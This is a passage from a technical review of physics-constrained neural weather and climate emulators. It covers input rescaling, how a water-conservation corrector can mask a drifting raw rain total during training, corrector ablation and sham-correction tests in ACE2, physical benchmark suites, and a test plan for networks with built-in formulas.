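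Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2024) built on this idea in *Climate-invariant machine learning*, using networks that emulate small-scale processes such as convection. They replaced three kinds of input:

- The amount of water vapour became relative humidity.
- Temperature became the buoyancy of an imagined parcel of air rising from near the surface, because convection depends on how much warmer and lighter the parcel is than its surroundings.
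- The heat that evaporation carries up from the surface became a ratio, divided by how far the air near the surface is from saturation.

They then trained networks on a cold simulated climate and tested them on a much warmer one. Networks with the original inputs made large errors in the warm tropics, while those with rescaled inputs kept most of their accuracy. The approach also worked in simulations from other atmospheric models. Rescaling improved accuracy in a new climate more than budget constraints did in the earlier cloud emulators, probably because it brings unfamiliar inputs back into the training range. A budget only relates the outputs to one another or to the inputs.

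These tests compared single predictions with a reference. In a climate simulation, each prediction also affects the next input, so small errors can grow. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Navigating the Noise* by running large ensembles of networks inside a climate model. Switching the humidity input from the amount of vapour to relative humidity improved both the single predictions and the full simulations. This switch is only one of the three changes, so the result supports the approach but doesn't test all of it.

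In the earlier cloud emulator of Beucler and colleagues, converting to relative humidity and back made the predictions less accurate, so a rescaling that helps in a new climate can reduce accuracy in the present one.

Choosing a scale is also a physical assumption that can be wrong. Relative humidity is a good input for convection, but in a genesis index, the choice between relative humidity and saturation deficit determines whether the number of storms rises or falls with warming. Both are reasonable measures of dryness, but only relative humidity stays nearly constant as the climate warms. An input that stays in range therefore does not necessarily control the outcome. Developers need a physical reason for the scale, as Finney and colleagues had when they tied the level of the ice formula to the freezing level. They also need to test the scale in a climate that the network has not seen.

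Such a test needs simulated data, since there are no observations of the future climate. The same simulations can serve as training data, and Lin and colleagues found that training on several climates improved both the single predictions and the full simulations. But this extends the range only as far as the simulations are accurate. Simulated future lightning or cyclone numbers may themselves depend on a formula fitted to the present climate.

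## How a corrector can hide a worsening network

A corrector can also cause trouble when the law it enforces is exact and the weather is ordinary. Chapman, Schreck and Sha (2026), in *Hard conservation correctors can hide a degrading model when training autoregressive emulators*, describe a climate emulator whose corrected output conserved water at every step of training while its raw rain forecasts grew steadily worse. They scored only the corrected output, so neither the training loss nor the usual conservation check revealed the fault.

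### A closed budget and a shrinking rain total

The emulator is CAMulator, which reproduces the climate model CAM6 in six-hour steps. Chapman, Schreck and colleagues (*CAMulator*, 2025) trained its first version for 113 epochs (passes through the data) without a corrector, then for 77 more with one. Like the corrector for FuXi, this corrector multiplies all rain by one factor $r$ to close the global water budget. The team noted at the time that it had no explicit safeguard against overcorrection.

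For the second version, Chapman, Schreck and Sha fine-tuned only the layers that produce the output, about 18% of the weights. The loss compared the corrected forecast with CAM6. This is a common choice, and Watt-Meyer and colleagues explain in ACE2 that applying the corrections before computing the loss avoids introducing a bias.

| Global rain | At the start | After 18 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Correction needed ($r-1$) | 2.4% | 24.1% |
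| Error of the raw total | −4.0% | −19.8% |
| Error of the corrected total | −1.7% | −0.5% |

After 18 epochs the network's raw total was 80.2% of the CAM6 value, and multiplying it by 1.241 gives 99.5%. The corrected total had therefore moved closer to the CAM6 value while the raw total moved further from it. The budget closed to machine precision throughout.

### Ruling out other causes

One possible cause was the training data, since a hard constraint conflicts with data that don't obey it. Chapman, Schreck and Sha put one year of CAM6 output, 1,459 six-hour steps from 1980, through the same budget calculation. The average correction was 0.024%, with a standard deviation of 2.22%, and the years 1980 to 1984 gave nearly the same figures. They attribute the spread to calculating the budget from six-hour averages rather than to CAM6 losing water. So a single step can need a correction of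 a few per cent, but a correction that stays above 10% must come from the network.

The drift happened in more than one training run. A second run with the same settings drifted further, and some of its steps needed corrections of more than 60%. The corrections for dry air and energy stayed near 0.01%, so the network had not become unstable in general.

The last suspected cause was rounding, which can distort a sum over tens of thousands of grid cells. Recomputing the sums at higher precision changed the correction by only a few tenths of a per cent.

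### Why the loss does not depend on the rain total

Let $P$ be the raw rain in every grid cell and $\sum P$ its global total. The budget requires a total of $Q$, which is the predicted evaporation minus the predicted increase of water in the air. The corrector $C$ then gives

$$C(P)=Q\,\frac{P}{\sum P}$$

Multiplying all the raw rain by a positive number $\alpha$ changes nothing, because $\alpha$ cancels:

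$$C(\alpha P)=Q\,\frac{\alpha P}{\alpha\sum P}=C(P)$$

The corrected forecast keeps each cell's share of the rain, but evaporation and storage alone determine the total. A loss that depends only on $C(P)$ is therefore the same for every $\alpha$, and its gradient never pushes the raw total up or down as a whole. Chapman, Schreck and Sha call this a scale degeneracy.

Three cells of equal area are enough to show it. Suppose the budget requires 10 mm of rain in total.

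| Cell | True rain (mm) | Raw rain | Corrected | Raw rain, doubled | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1.25 | 2 | 1.25 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 2.50 | 4 | 2.50 |
| C | 7 | 5 | 6.25 | 10 | 6.25 |
| Total | 10 | 8 | 10 | 16 | 10 |
| Sum of squared errors | | 6 | 2.4 | 14 | 2.4 |

The factor $r$ is 1.25 for the first forecast and 0.625 for the doubled one, so both have the same corrected rain. Doubling the forecast rain raises the raw error from 6 to 14 but leaves the corrected error at 2.4.

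Training can still improve the pattern. If the network removes the false rain in cell A and leaves the other two cells at 2 and 5 mm, the corrected error falls from 2.4 to 0.04. But raw forecasts of 0, 3 and 7 mm, of 0, 1.5 and 3.5 mm, and of 0, 6 and 14 mm all have the right pattern and a corrected error of zero, so the loss does not favor the first.

Chapman, Schreck and Sha confirmed the algebra by multiplying rain from CAM6 by factors from 0.5 to 1.5. The corrected field and its loss stayed the same, while the loss on the raw field changed substantially.

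The degeneracy explains why nothing stopped the drift, but not why the rain decreased. They did not isolate the cause. Rain shares weights with other variables, so a change that improves temperature, for example, may have lowered the raw rain as a side effect. Squared error may also have contributed, since it tends to favour too little rain when heavy showers are hard to locate. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks the weights during training, was switched off, so it was not the cause. The raw total eventually levelled off, probably because the pattern of rain or other variables had also begun to change, which does affect the loss.

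The same reasoning may explain why only the water correction grew. The mass and energy corrections acted on surface pressure, temperature and humidity, which other parts of the loss still constrained. The loss had no comparable term for total raw rain.

### Asking what a correction erases

The problem is not specific to rain. Chapman, Schreck and Sha propose a test that developers can apply to any differentiable corrector before training. For a raw output $\hat{x}$, they look for small changes $v$ that the correction removes. In symbols, these satisfy

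$$J_C(\hat{x})\,v=0$$

where $J_C$ contains the slopes of every corrected value with respect to every raw value. A loss on the corrected output has no gradient along such a change. This does harm only if the change matters physically and no other part of the loss constrains it.

Some cases can be worked out by hand:

- **Moving to the nearest consistent forecast.** Suppose two values must add up to 10, and the corrector splits any shortfall equally between them. Raw forecasts of 3 and 5, or of 1 and 3, both become 4 and 6. The correction erases any equal shift of the two values.
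- **Shifting the surface pressure.** ACE2's corrector subtracts any change in the global average pressure of dry air. Adding 5 hPa to the raw pressure everywhere therefore has almost no effect on the corrected pressure.
- **Computing some variables from others.** A formula layer without bounds erases nothing, because it passes on the variables that the network predicts and only adds the derived ones.

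A corrector that clips negative values to zero, like the final layer of AIFS, erases any difference between them. For example, raw rain values of −0.1 and −3 mm both become zero.

Clipping hides less of a network's error than rescaling does. When rain falls at a point where the raw output is negative, the clipped forecast is visibly wrong and the loss includes the error, although the gradient there is zero. Where the weather is dry, a raw output of −0.1 mm is physically no different from one of −3 mm. If developers scored the raw output instead, the drizzle that the bound removed from AIFS could return. Scoring the raw output only where rain fell could avoid this, because it would correct missed rain without penalising negative values elsewhere.

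The same difficulty arises in other fields. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) deals with networks whose proposed actions pass through a safety filter. The gradient can vanish where changing the proposed action does not change the filtered one, so the paper's navigation example adds a loss that compares the proposed action directly with an expert's.

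Language models have a close parallel to the rain total. They score each possible next word and convert the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so, as *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) points out, the usual loss can't reveal a drift in the scores' overall level. An added penalty that depends on that level does respond to the drift.

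### Scoring the raw output

Chapman, Schreck and Sha resumed training from the network that needed a 24% correction, with two changes. They computed the forecast error from the raw output, and they added a penalty for its water imbalance:

$$L=L_{\text{raw}}+0.1\,(r-1)^2$$

The delivered forecast still went through the corrector, so its budget still closed exactly. In the three-cell example, the penalty term $(r-1)^2$ is 0.06 for the first raw forecast and 0.14 for the doubled one. If the network halved its raw rain instead, $r$ would be 2.5 and the term would be 2.25. The penalty is much larger for too little rain than for too much, which suits a network whose rain is shrinking.

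The correction fell from 24% to below 1% within one epoch and stayed near zero for the next 64 epochs. Over the last five, it averaged 0.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.9%.

A smaller correction alone is weak evidence of a better network, because the penalty directly targets the size of the correction. The network could also reach $r=1$ by predicting too little evaporation to match its low rain. The raw rain total is a more independent check, and it returned to about the CAM6 value. This check still relies on unbiased evaporation and storage, and the researchers did not measure how accurate the location of the rain was in the raw forecasts.

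### Which of the two changes mattered

To separate the two changes, Chapman, Schreck and Sha ran four short trainings from the same starting network, each lasting four epochs.

| Output used for the forecast error | Imbalance penalty | Correction needed |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | No | 60 to 70% within one epoch, then somewhat less |
| Corrected | Yes | 0.5% on average |
| Raw | No | 1.1% on average |
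| Raw | Yes | 0.1% on average |

Only the run with corrected output and no penalty drifted. Its raw rain total fell to about 40% below CAM6's, while the totals of the other three runs stayed close to CAM6's. Changing either setting alone was therefore enough to prevent the drift over these four epochs.

Each row is a single run, and the correction varied from step to step by 1.6 to 3.1 percentage points in the stable runs, so the differences between 0.1, 0.5 and 1.1% do not show which remedy is best. The drifting run differs from the stable runs by far more, and the two longer trainings had already drifted in the same way. The size of the drift in the short run is not comparable with that in the longer trainings, because the settings for the short runs made the network drift faster.

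The researchers prefer to score the raw output because this constrains the rain total directly, whereas the penalty works only if its weight is well chosen.

### The delivered forecasts did not measurably worsen

Chapman, Schreck and Sha state that they have not shown that the drift harmed the corrected forecasts, and the error in those forecasts' global rain total even shrank. They also do not claim that the remedy makes forecasts or simulated climates more accurate.

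The drift is still a risk for two reasons. The delivered rain total comes increasingly from the predicted evaporation and storage, so an error in either becomes an error in the rain. And a single global factor can't repair regional errors. If the raw rain is 20% too low everywhere, multiplying it by 1.25 corrects it exactly. If it is 40% too low in the tropics and correct elsewhere, and half of the world's rain falls in the tropics, the same factor corrects the global total but leaves tropical rain 25% too low and makes the rest 25% too high.

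A long simulation could make this worse, because each corrected state becomes the next input. The researchers did not test long free-running simulations under large corrections. They studied only one emulator and one water corrector, and did not try training the emulator without the corrector and adding it afterward.

### The earlier benefits of the same corrector

This failure does not cancel the benefits reported for the same kind of corrector. With it, FuXi produced less drizzle and had better rain scores. Sha, Schreck and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the contribution of terrain-following coordinates and conservation schemes*, repeated the comparison with a version of FuXi whose vertical levels follow the terrain, and checked the forecasts against satellite measurements of rain. The correctors again reduced drizzle but neither improved nor worsened forecasts of rain above 25 mm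 a day.

The first version of CAMulator also produced less light rain than CAM6, the model it was trained to copy. Its share of dry days was nearly double that of CAM6 and much closer to observations. Long simulations were stable with and without the corrector.

The three-cell example shows how a corrector can reduce drizzle and still let the raw total drift. Sha and colleagues credit the improvement to the extra training loss. That loss penalizes drizzle in the wrong places, such as cell A, because it changes each cell's share of the rain, but does not penalize an error that multiplies all rain by the same factor.

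Scoring the raw output could therefore lose part of the benefit. In the example, removing the false rain from cell A lowers the squared error by 1 in the raw output but by 2.3 in the corrected output. Scoring the corrected output and adding a penalty for imbalance might keep the stronger incentive and still control the total. That combination was stable in the short runs, but Chapman, Schreck and Sha did not report how either remedy affects drizzle.

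The earlier studies measured rain after correction, so they can't show whether their own networks drifted. ACE2 rescales rain in the same way and has no penalty for imbalance. Its raw rain could still have drifted during training, even though its atmospheric moisture did not drift in a 1,000-year run. Chapman, Schreck and Sha do not claim that ACE2 has this fault, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) later found in *Evaluating Predictor-Corrector Dependence in Hard-Constrained Climate Emulators* that training ACE2 with the corrector made its uncorrected rain forecasts worse over the first three days.

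Developers can detect a worsening network by recording $r$ and the raw budget residual throughout training, and by scoring both the raw and the corrected forecast. The global sums need enough numerical precision. In a sample of 30 steps, a 16-bit number format common in machine learning shifted the correction by 0.22% on average and by up to 0.52%. These shifts are too small to hide a drift of 24%, but they are comparable to the average correction of a healthy network.

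## Testing a network that has a formula inside it

A network with a hard constraint satisfies its formula even before training. If the last layer computes relative humidity from temperature and dew point, the three values agree even when the weights are random. A zero residual therefore shows only that the developers programmed the layer correctly. To test whether the formula helps, they have to score every output separately, check relations that nobody built in, and compare the network with otherwise identical ones that lack the formula or contain a wrong one.

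### Passing by construction

*HydroTuring* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for river models, includes some deliberately broken models to make sure that its tests catch them. Two of these show that neither a closed water budget nor accurate streamflow is enough on its own to establish that a model is physically sound. One calculates the stored water as whatever amount balances the budget, so the budget always closes, but the store ends up outside its physical range. The other loses 15% of its water to a hidden sink and still reaches an NSE of 0.93, compared with 0.97 for an intact model fitted to the same streamflow.

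Obeying more constraints doesn't necessarily reduce the error either. *Physics2Weight* (2026) tested networks that solve four standard equations of physics. Enforcing physical constraints cut the median number of violations from 3 to 1 for one equation and from 2 to 0 for another, but did not make the solutions more accurate for any of the four.

A small loss of accuracy does not show that a constraint is right, though developers sometimes argue that it does. In *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap*, Kriuk (2026) trained decision trees to classify 26,681 Eurasian fires by severity and forced the predicted severity to only rise or only fall as temperature, humidity, wind or rain increased. When the trees also received latitude and longitude, the rules lowered the score by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the coordinates, the same kind of rules lowered it by 0.35.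 The coordinates carried much of the information in the weather data, so trees that had them could largely do without the constrained variables.

A model that ignores temperature cannot break a rule about the direction of temperature's effect. Enforcing such a rule should therefore reduce accuracy no more than removing temperature would. If the constrained model scores clearly below a model without temperature, that suggests a fault in training. This limit does not apply to equations such as a water budget, which a model can't satisfy by ignoring its inputs. Kriuk used a single random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training, and considers differences below 0.022 too small to interpret.

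### Switching the correction on and off

A corrector makes testing harder because the final forecast combines the network's skill with the correction. Zhang and colleagues separated the two in the climate emulator ACE2, whose corrector conserves dry air and water and removes negative rain. They trained the released network for another 2,400 steps with the corrector either on or off, then ran each network both ways, which gives four combinations.

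They also distinguish three ways of scoring a forecast:

- The corrected forecast measures the whole system.
- The raw output at each step of a corrected rollout measures the network while it still receives corrected inputs.
- A rollout with the corrector off throughout measures how the network copes with its own errors.

A corrector might also help for reasons unrelated to physics. For example, any small adjustment during training might steady the network. To test this, Zhang and colleagues used sham corrections, which scramble where the real correction acts. One moves it to the wrong longitudes, another shuffles it between latitude bands, and a third randomises its pattern but keeps the same mix of large and small features. If a sham works as well as the real correction, the benefit does not depend on where the correction is applied.

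### Small gains in ACE2 forecasts

The corrector worked as its construction guarantees. In three-day forecasts, the global average pressure of dry air drifted by at most 0.06 pascals (Pa) when the corrector was used in both training and forecasting, and by 1,332 Pa when it was used in neither. The average water imbalance fell from about 6.9 mm a day to practically zero. Negative rain, which covered 33% of the globe without the corrector, disappeared. These figures are averages over three seeds.

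The effect on accuracy was much smaller. Zhang and colleagues measured it with nine seeds and forecasts from four months of 1940. The table shows the percentage by which the official correction lowered the root-mean-square error, with 95% intervals in brackets. Each network used the same kind of correction in training and forecasting.

| Forecast | Compared with no correction | Compared with correction at the wrong longitudes |
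|---|---|---|
| Temperature near the ground, 1 day | 0.98 (0.90 to 1.06) | 0.95 (0.89 to 1.01) |
| Temperature near the ground, 3 days | 0.68 (0.44 to 0.92) | 0.83 (0.64 to 1.02) |
| Height of the 500 hPa surface, 1 day | 4.80 (3.97 to 5.66) | 0.92 (0.78 to 1.06) |
| Height of the 500 hPa surface, 3 days | 0.87 (0.48 to 1.27) | 0.69 (0.50 to 0.89) |
| Rain, 1 day | 2.62 (2.26 to 2.98) | 3.53 (3.15 to 3.90) |
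| Rain, 3 days | 0.00 (−0.53 to 0.54) | 1.79 (1.34 to 2.23) |

The other two shams gave nearly the same results as the shift in longitude. Zhang and colleagues had decided that an improvement would matter in practice if it reached 0.5% for temperature and 5% for height or rain. Only the temperature gains met that standard.

Comparing the two columns shows why a test needs both controls. The official correction lowered the one-day height error by 4.8%, but the misplaced correction, or sham, achieved most of that reduction too. One likely reason is that ACE2 corrects dry air by changing the surface pressure equally everywhere, and moving a uniform correction east or west leaves it unchanged. The sham may therefore have kept the useful part of the physics. For rain at three days, the official correction was no better than no correction, and it beat the sham only because the sham made the forecasts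 worse.

### Raw rain forecasts over a month

The four combinations of training and forecasting show how much the network came to depend on its corrector. Before running them, Zhang and colleagues registered a prediction that training with the corrector would make uncorrected forecasts worse, and by more at longer lead times. The table gives the average rain errors, scaled so that 100 is the error with no correction in training or forecasting.

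| Corrector in training | Corrector in forecast | 1 day | 3 days | 10 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Off | On | 100 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| On | Off | 160 | 107 | 87 | 84 |
| On | On | 99 | 99 | 100 | 101 |

The prediction failed. Training with the corrector raised the uncorrected rain error by 60% at one day and 7% at three days, but lowered it by 13% at ten days and 16% at 30 days. The direction of the change was the same in all three seeds at every lead time. Three seeds are too few for a firm conclusion, because a unanimous result would occur by chance one time in eight if the corrector had no effect.

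The reversal at ten days was also limited to rain. The uncorrected errors in temperature and pressure-surface height were still 12% and 9% higher for the network trained with the corrector. Its lower rain error may not mean that it forecast rain better, because weak, smooth rain tends to have a lower squared error at ten days. If the network needed the corrector to scale up its rain, its uncorrected rain would be weaker and have this advantage, which would disappear when the corrector restored the total. The last row of the table fits this explanation, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it. They suggest checking the average and variability of the rain as well as its error.

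With the corrector on, the two networks' rain errors differed by no more than about 1% in forecasts up to ten days ahead. Someone who scored only the corrected forecasts would have missed a 60% difference in the raw output.

Scoring the raw rain during training helped here, as it did when Chapman, Schreck and Sha used it to stop the rain total from drifting. Zhang and colleagues added a small penalty for errors in the raw rain and repeated the test with nine seeds. The uncorrected error at three days went from 4.9% higher than that of the network trained without the corrector to 4.4% lower. The corrected one-day forecast also improved by 0.7%. Both improvements occurred with all nine seeds.

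These experiments have two limitations. The released ACE2's training data included 1940, the year of the test forecasts. Its developers also trained it with the corrector, so the "off" networks had only 2,400 steps to adapt to working without one. Training from scratch might give different results.

Zhang and colleagues found a stronger dependence in a much simpler system, a network that predicts how heat spreads among 101 points. A correction keeps the total heat constant by subtracting the average change from every point. When it was removed, networks trained with the correction made errors 27 times as large as those of networks trained without it, averaged over nine seeds. Restoring the correction cut their error by 93%, whereas a random correction of the same size increased it by 3%.

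### PhysMetrics.Weather

In 2026, several groups published test suites that check physical behaviour beyond a single formula. PhysMetrics.Weather, by Kasteleyn and colleagues, applies nine measures to ten-day global forecasts. Three track the amounts of dry air, water and energy, three measure how the wind's energy is divided between large and small features, and three check the balance between wind, pressure and temperature.

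One of the wind measures is effective resolution, the wavelength at which the forecast winds have lost half of the energy they should have. GraphCast's rose from 320 km after 12 hours to 1,127 km after ten days as its forecasts blurred. NeuralGCM's stayed at 315 km, the finest scale its grid allows. The balance measures showed a different fault in FuXi, whose winds departed from geostrophic balance by 5 m/s more than ERA5's after 12 hours and by 29 m/s more after ten days.

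A network with a dry-air corrector would automatically pass the dry-air measure. A closed water budget would not guarantee a pass on the water measure, which compares the forecast's trend in atmospheric moisture with ERA5's. If a network forecasts 3.2 mm of evaporation and 2.8 mm of rain a day, and the air gains the remaining 0.4 mm, the budget closes exactly. But in ten days the air gains 4 mm, about a sixth of all the water it normally holds. Likewise, a closed energy budget would not guarantee a pass on the energy measure.

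A hydrostatic formula layer would reduce the balance residual to zero, but this would not give a perfect result. Kasteleyn and colleagues subtract ERA5's own residual, so a forecast with zero residual appears too balanced.

### ExtremePhysBench

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ExtremePhysBench*, concentrate on extreme weather. They selected 820 heat, cold, rain and tropical cyclone events from 2022 to 2025 before looking at any forecast, so no model could influence the choice. For each event they calculate quantities such as the transport of moisture or the spin of the air, once from the forecast and once from ERA5. There are 25 of these quantities in total. The difference becomes a score:

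$$q = 100\,e^{-(E/S)^2}$$

$E$ is the error and $S$ is a fixed tolerance for that quantity. An error of half the tolerance scores 78, and an error equal to the tolerance scores 37.

Among six neural models, FengWu had the highest overall score, 46, and FourCastNet 3 the lowest, 36. The US physics-based model GFS scored 27, but it started from its own analysis of the weather, while the neural models started from ERA5, which was also the reference for scoring. GFS scored 30 when judged against its own analysis.

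The scores for individual processes are more useful to a developer. For heavy rain, GraphCast best reproduced the amount of water vapour in the air, while FengWu best reproduced the winds that bring the vapour in. Ordinary error measures can miss such differences. In forecasts of the tropical cyclone Meari, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast were within 10% of each other on all 15 ordinary error measures, but their physics scores differed by 9.5 points. Overall, the physics scores ranked the models much as ordinary errors did, with a rank correlation of 0.89, though the correlation was lower for tropical cyclones, at 0.70.

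No built-in formula would guarantee a perfect score on this suite. The suite includes hydrostatic balance, but Wang and colleagues also compare the forecast's residual with ERA5's, which is not zero, so a network that enforced the balance exactly would not match ERA5. The other quantities depend on how temperature, moisture and wind vary from place to place, and a budget or humidity formula does not determine most of that variation.

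### HydroTuring

HydroTuring tests river models with 37 controlled experiments. It generates artificial weather for each run. Many experiments change one thing and compare the results. For example, a 60 mm storm should produce more runoff on a wet catchment than on a dry one, and extra rain should never lower the flow on a later day.

Li and colleagues tried the experiments on 18 models with correct physics and 59 with a known fault, and kept only the experiments that separated the two groups. Separating them requires several random weather sequences. One faulty model, which can't produce more than 25 mm of runoff a day, passed the extreme-rain experiment with 4 of 10 sequences.

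All 32 models evaluated closed their water budgets over the whole record. Five versions of Wang and Gupta's mass-conserving perceptron, saved at different points in training, closed the budget to within 0.001% of the rain, but each failed between two and six other experiments. In one version, the wet catchment produced 2.3 mm less runoff from the 60 mm storm than the dry catchment did.

A model with a built-in water balance would therefore automatically pass only the part of HydroTuring that checks whether the budget closes. It could still fail the same experiments' other checks, which test whether stores stay within their capacity and whether evaporation stays within what the air can take up.

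An LSTM used for flood forecasting failed 6 of the 11 experiments that its output allowed. When Li and colleagues scaled up the largest storm by a total of 526 mm, only 35 mm of the added rain reached the river, although the soil could hold no more than 320 mm. The LSTM might not fail on a real river, because the catchment and weather in the experiments are invented and may have been far outside its training data. Li and colleagues also had to estimate some of its inputs. Nearly half of all combinations of model and experiment received no result, mostly because the models output too little to be tested.

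### A test plan for a humidity formula and a fire index

The suites can't test every formula, so developers need their own comparisons. For example, a network might forecast temperature, dew point, wind and rain at weather stations, with one formula layer that computes relative humidity from temperature and dew point and another that computes a fire index from the weather. The plan below combines methods from the studies above, but nobody has yet applied all of it to one network.

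Developers should train an **unconstrained twin**, a network with the same design, data and starting weights that predicts humidity and the fire index directly. They should compare the two networks station by station, because an average can hide failures. *To bucket or not to bucket?* (Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues, 2024) made a similar comparison for British rivers. The hybrid with a realistic bucket model had almost as high a median NSE as the LSTM alone. But in 44 catchments it did worse than simply predicting the average flow, while the LSTM did so in only 3. Most of the 44 were also the worst catchments for the bucket model alone, which suggests faulty rainfall or evaporation data.

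The formula is also worth scoring without the network, for example by feeding it forecasts from a physics-based model, because a simple baseline can be surprisingly strong. *From hydrological laws to catchment models* (2026) reports that a single river model with 35 fixed coefficients per catchment matched the median NSE of two LSTMs on three continents.

Developers can apply the formula after training by calculating humidity from the temperature and dew point predicted by the twin without the formula layer. If this humidity is as accurate as that from the network with the layer, the formula is useful for consistency but does not need to be part of training.

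**One test is to give a version of the network wrong coefficients.** If a developer lowers the coefficient $a$ in the Magnus formula by 20%, the formula gives a relative humidity of 78% instead of 73% for air at 20 °C with a dew point of 15 °C. The network can still output 73%, but only by forecasting a dew point of 13.8 °C. If the loss includes the dew point, the fault must therefore appear as an error in either humidity or dew point. If the loss leaves the dew point out, the network can compensate fully for the wrong coefficient. For a fire index, the developer could reverse the effect of humidity.

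If the wrong version of the formula scores as well as the right one on every output, the network is compensating for the error, and the formula's accuracy has little effect on the forecast. The LSTM compensated in this way for the deliberately misordered bucket model. The entropy measure described earlier can show how much the network compensates, but only when the network sets the formula's coefficients.

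Developers can **leave the hottest, driest and windiest days out of training** and test on them. Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025) did the equivalent for rivers in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, training on low flows and testing on high ones. A twin network without the formula needs to be trained and tested the same way to show whether the formula slows the growth of errors.

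Testers should also withhold whole regions from training. In Kriuk's fire data, the unconstrained network scored 0.83 when training and test fires were mixed at random, but 0.60 when they came from separate blocks of land. Nearby fires share much of their weather and surroundings, so a random split makes the test too easy.

**Each input needs its own score**, because errors in air temperature and dew point can cancel and still give an accurate humidity. Developers can also replace one forecast input at a time with the observed value to see how much of the humidity error it causes. For example, if the air is at 30 °C with a dew point of 10 °C, and the network forecasts 28 °C and 12 °C, they can recalculate humidity from the observed 30 °C and the forecast 12 °C.

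| Temperature | Dew point | Relative humidity |
|---|---|---|
| Observed, 30 °C | Observed, 10 °C | 29% |
| Forecast, 28 °C | Forecast, 12 °C | 37% |
| Observed, 30 °C | Forecast, 12 °C | 33% |
| Forecast, 28 °C | Observed, 10 °C | 32% |

Correcting either input removes about half of the error, so improving only the temperature forecast would not be enough.

The fire index also needs to be compared with recorded fires, which are imperfect evidence but test the index itself. Comparing the forecast index with the same index calculated from observed weather tests the weather forecast, but it can miss a fault in the index because the fault affects both values.

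**Every test should be repeated with several seeds.** If two versions were equally good, a particular one would do better with each of five seeds by chance only once in 32 times. With five seeds each, the network with the formula, the twin and the version with wrong coefficients would need 15 training runs, and withholding extremes from the first two would add 10. Developers should write down beforehand which differences would matter, as Zhang and colleagues did.

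**Monitoring after release.** The humidity layer prevents the dew point from exceeding the temperature, so developers should record how often the network's raw dew point breaks this limit and by how much. If this happens in 3% of forecasts during testing and later in 12%, something in the network or its input data has probably changed. Developers should also count the range flags. Neither record requires observations, so developers can notice a problem before the forecast errors are known.

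| Test | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Residual of the built-in formula | Programming errors in the layer | Whether the forecast is accurate or the formula is right |
| Unconstrained twin | How much accuracy the formula adds or costs | Whether a gain comes from the physics or from any similar restriction |
| Formula applied after training | Whether the network benefits from training with the formula | Whether the formula is right |
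| Wrong coefficients | Whether the network compensates for a false formula | Whether the usual coefficients are the best ones |
| Withheld extremes and regions | How quickly errors grow outside the training data | What happens in conditions that no record contains |
| Error of each input | Which variable causes the error, and whether errors cancel | Faults in the formula itself |
| Recorded fires | Whether the index follows the actual hazard | How dangerous the weather was on days when nothing ignited |
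| Size of corrections | A network or data source that is changing | Errors that already satisfy the limit |
| Range flags | Use of the formula in unfamiliar conditions | Familiar values whose relation to the hazard has changed |
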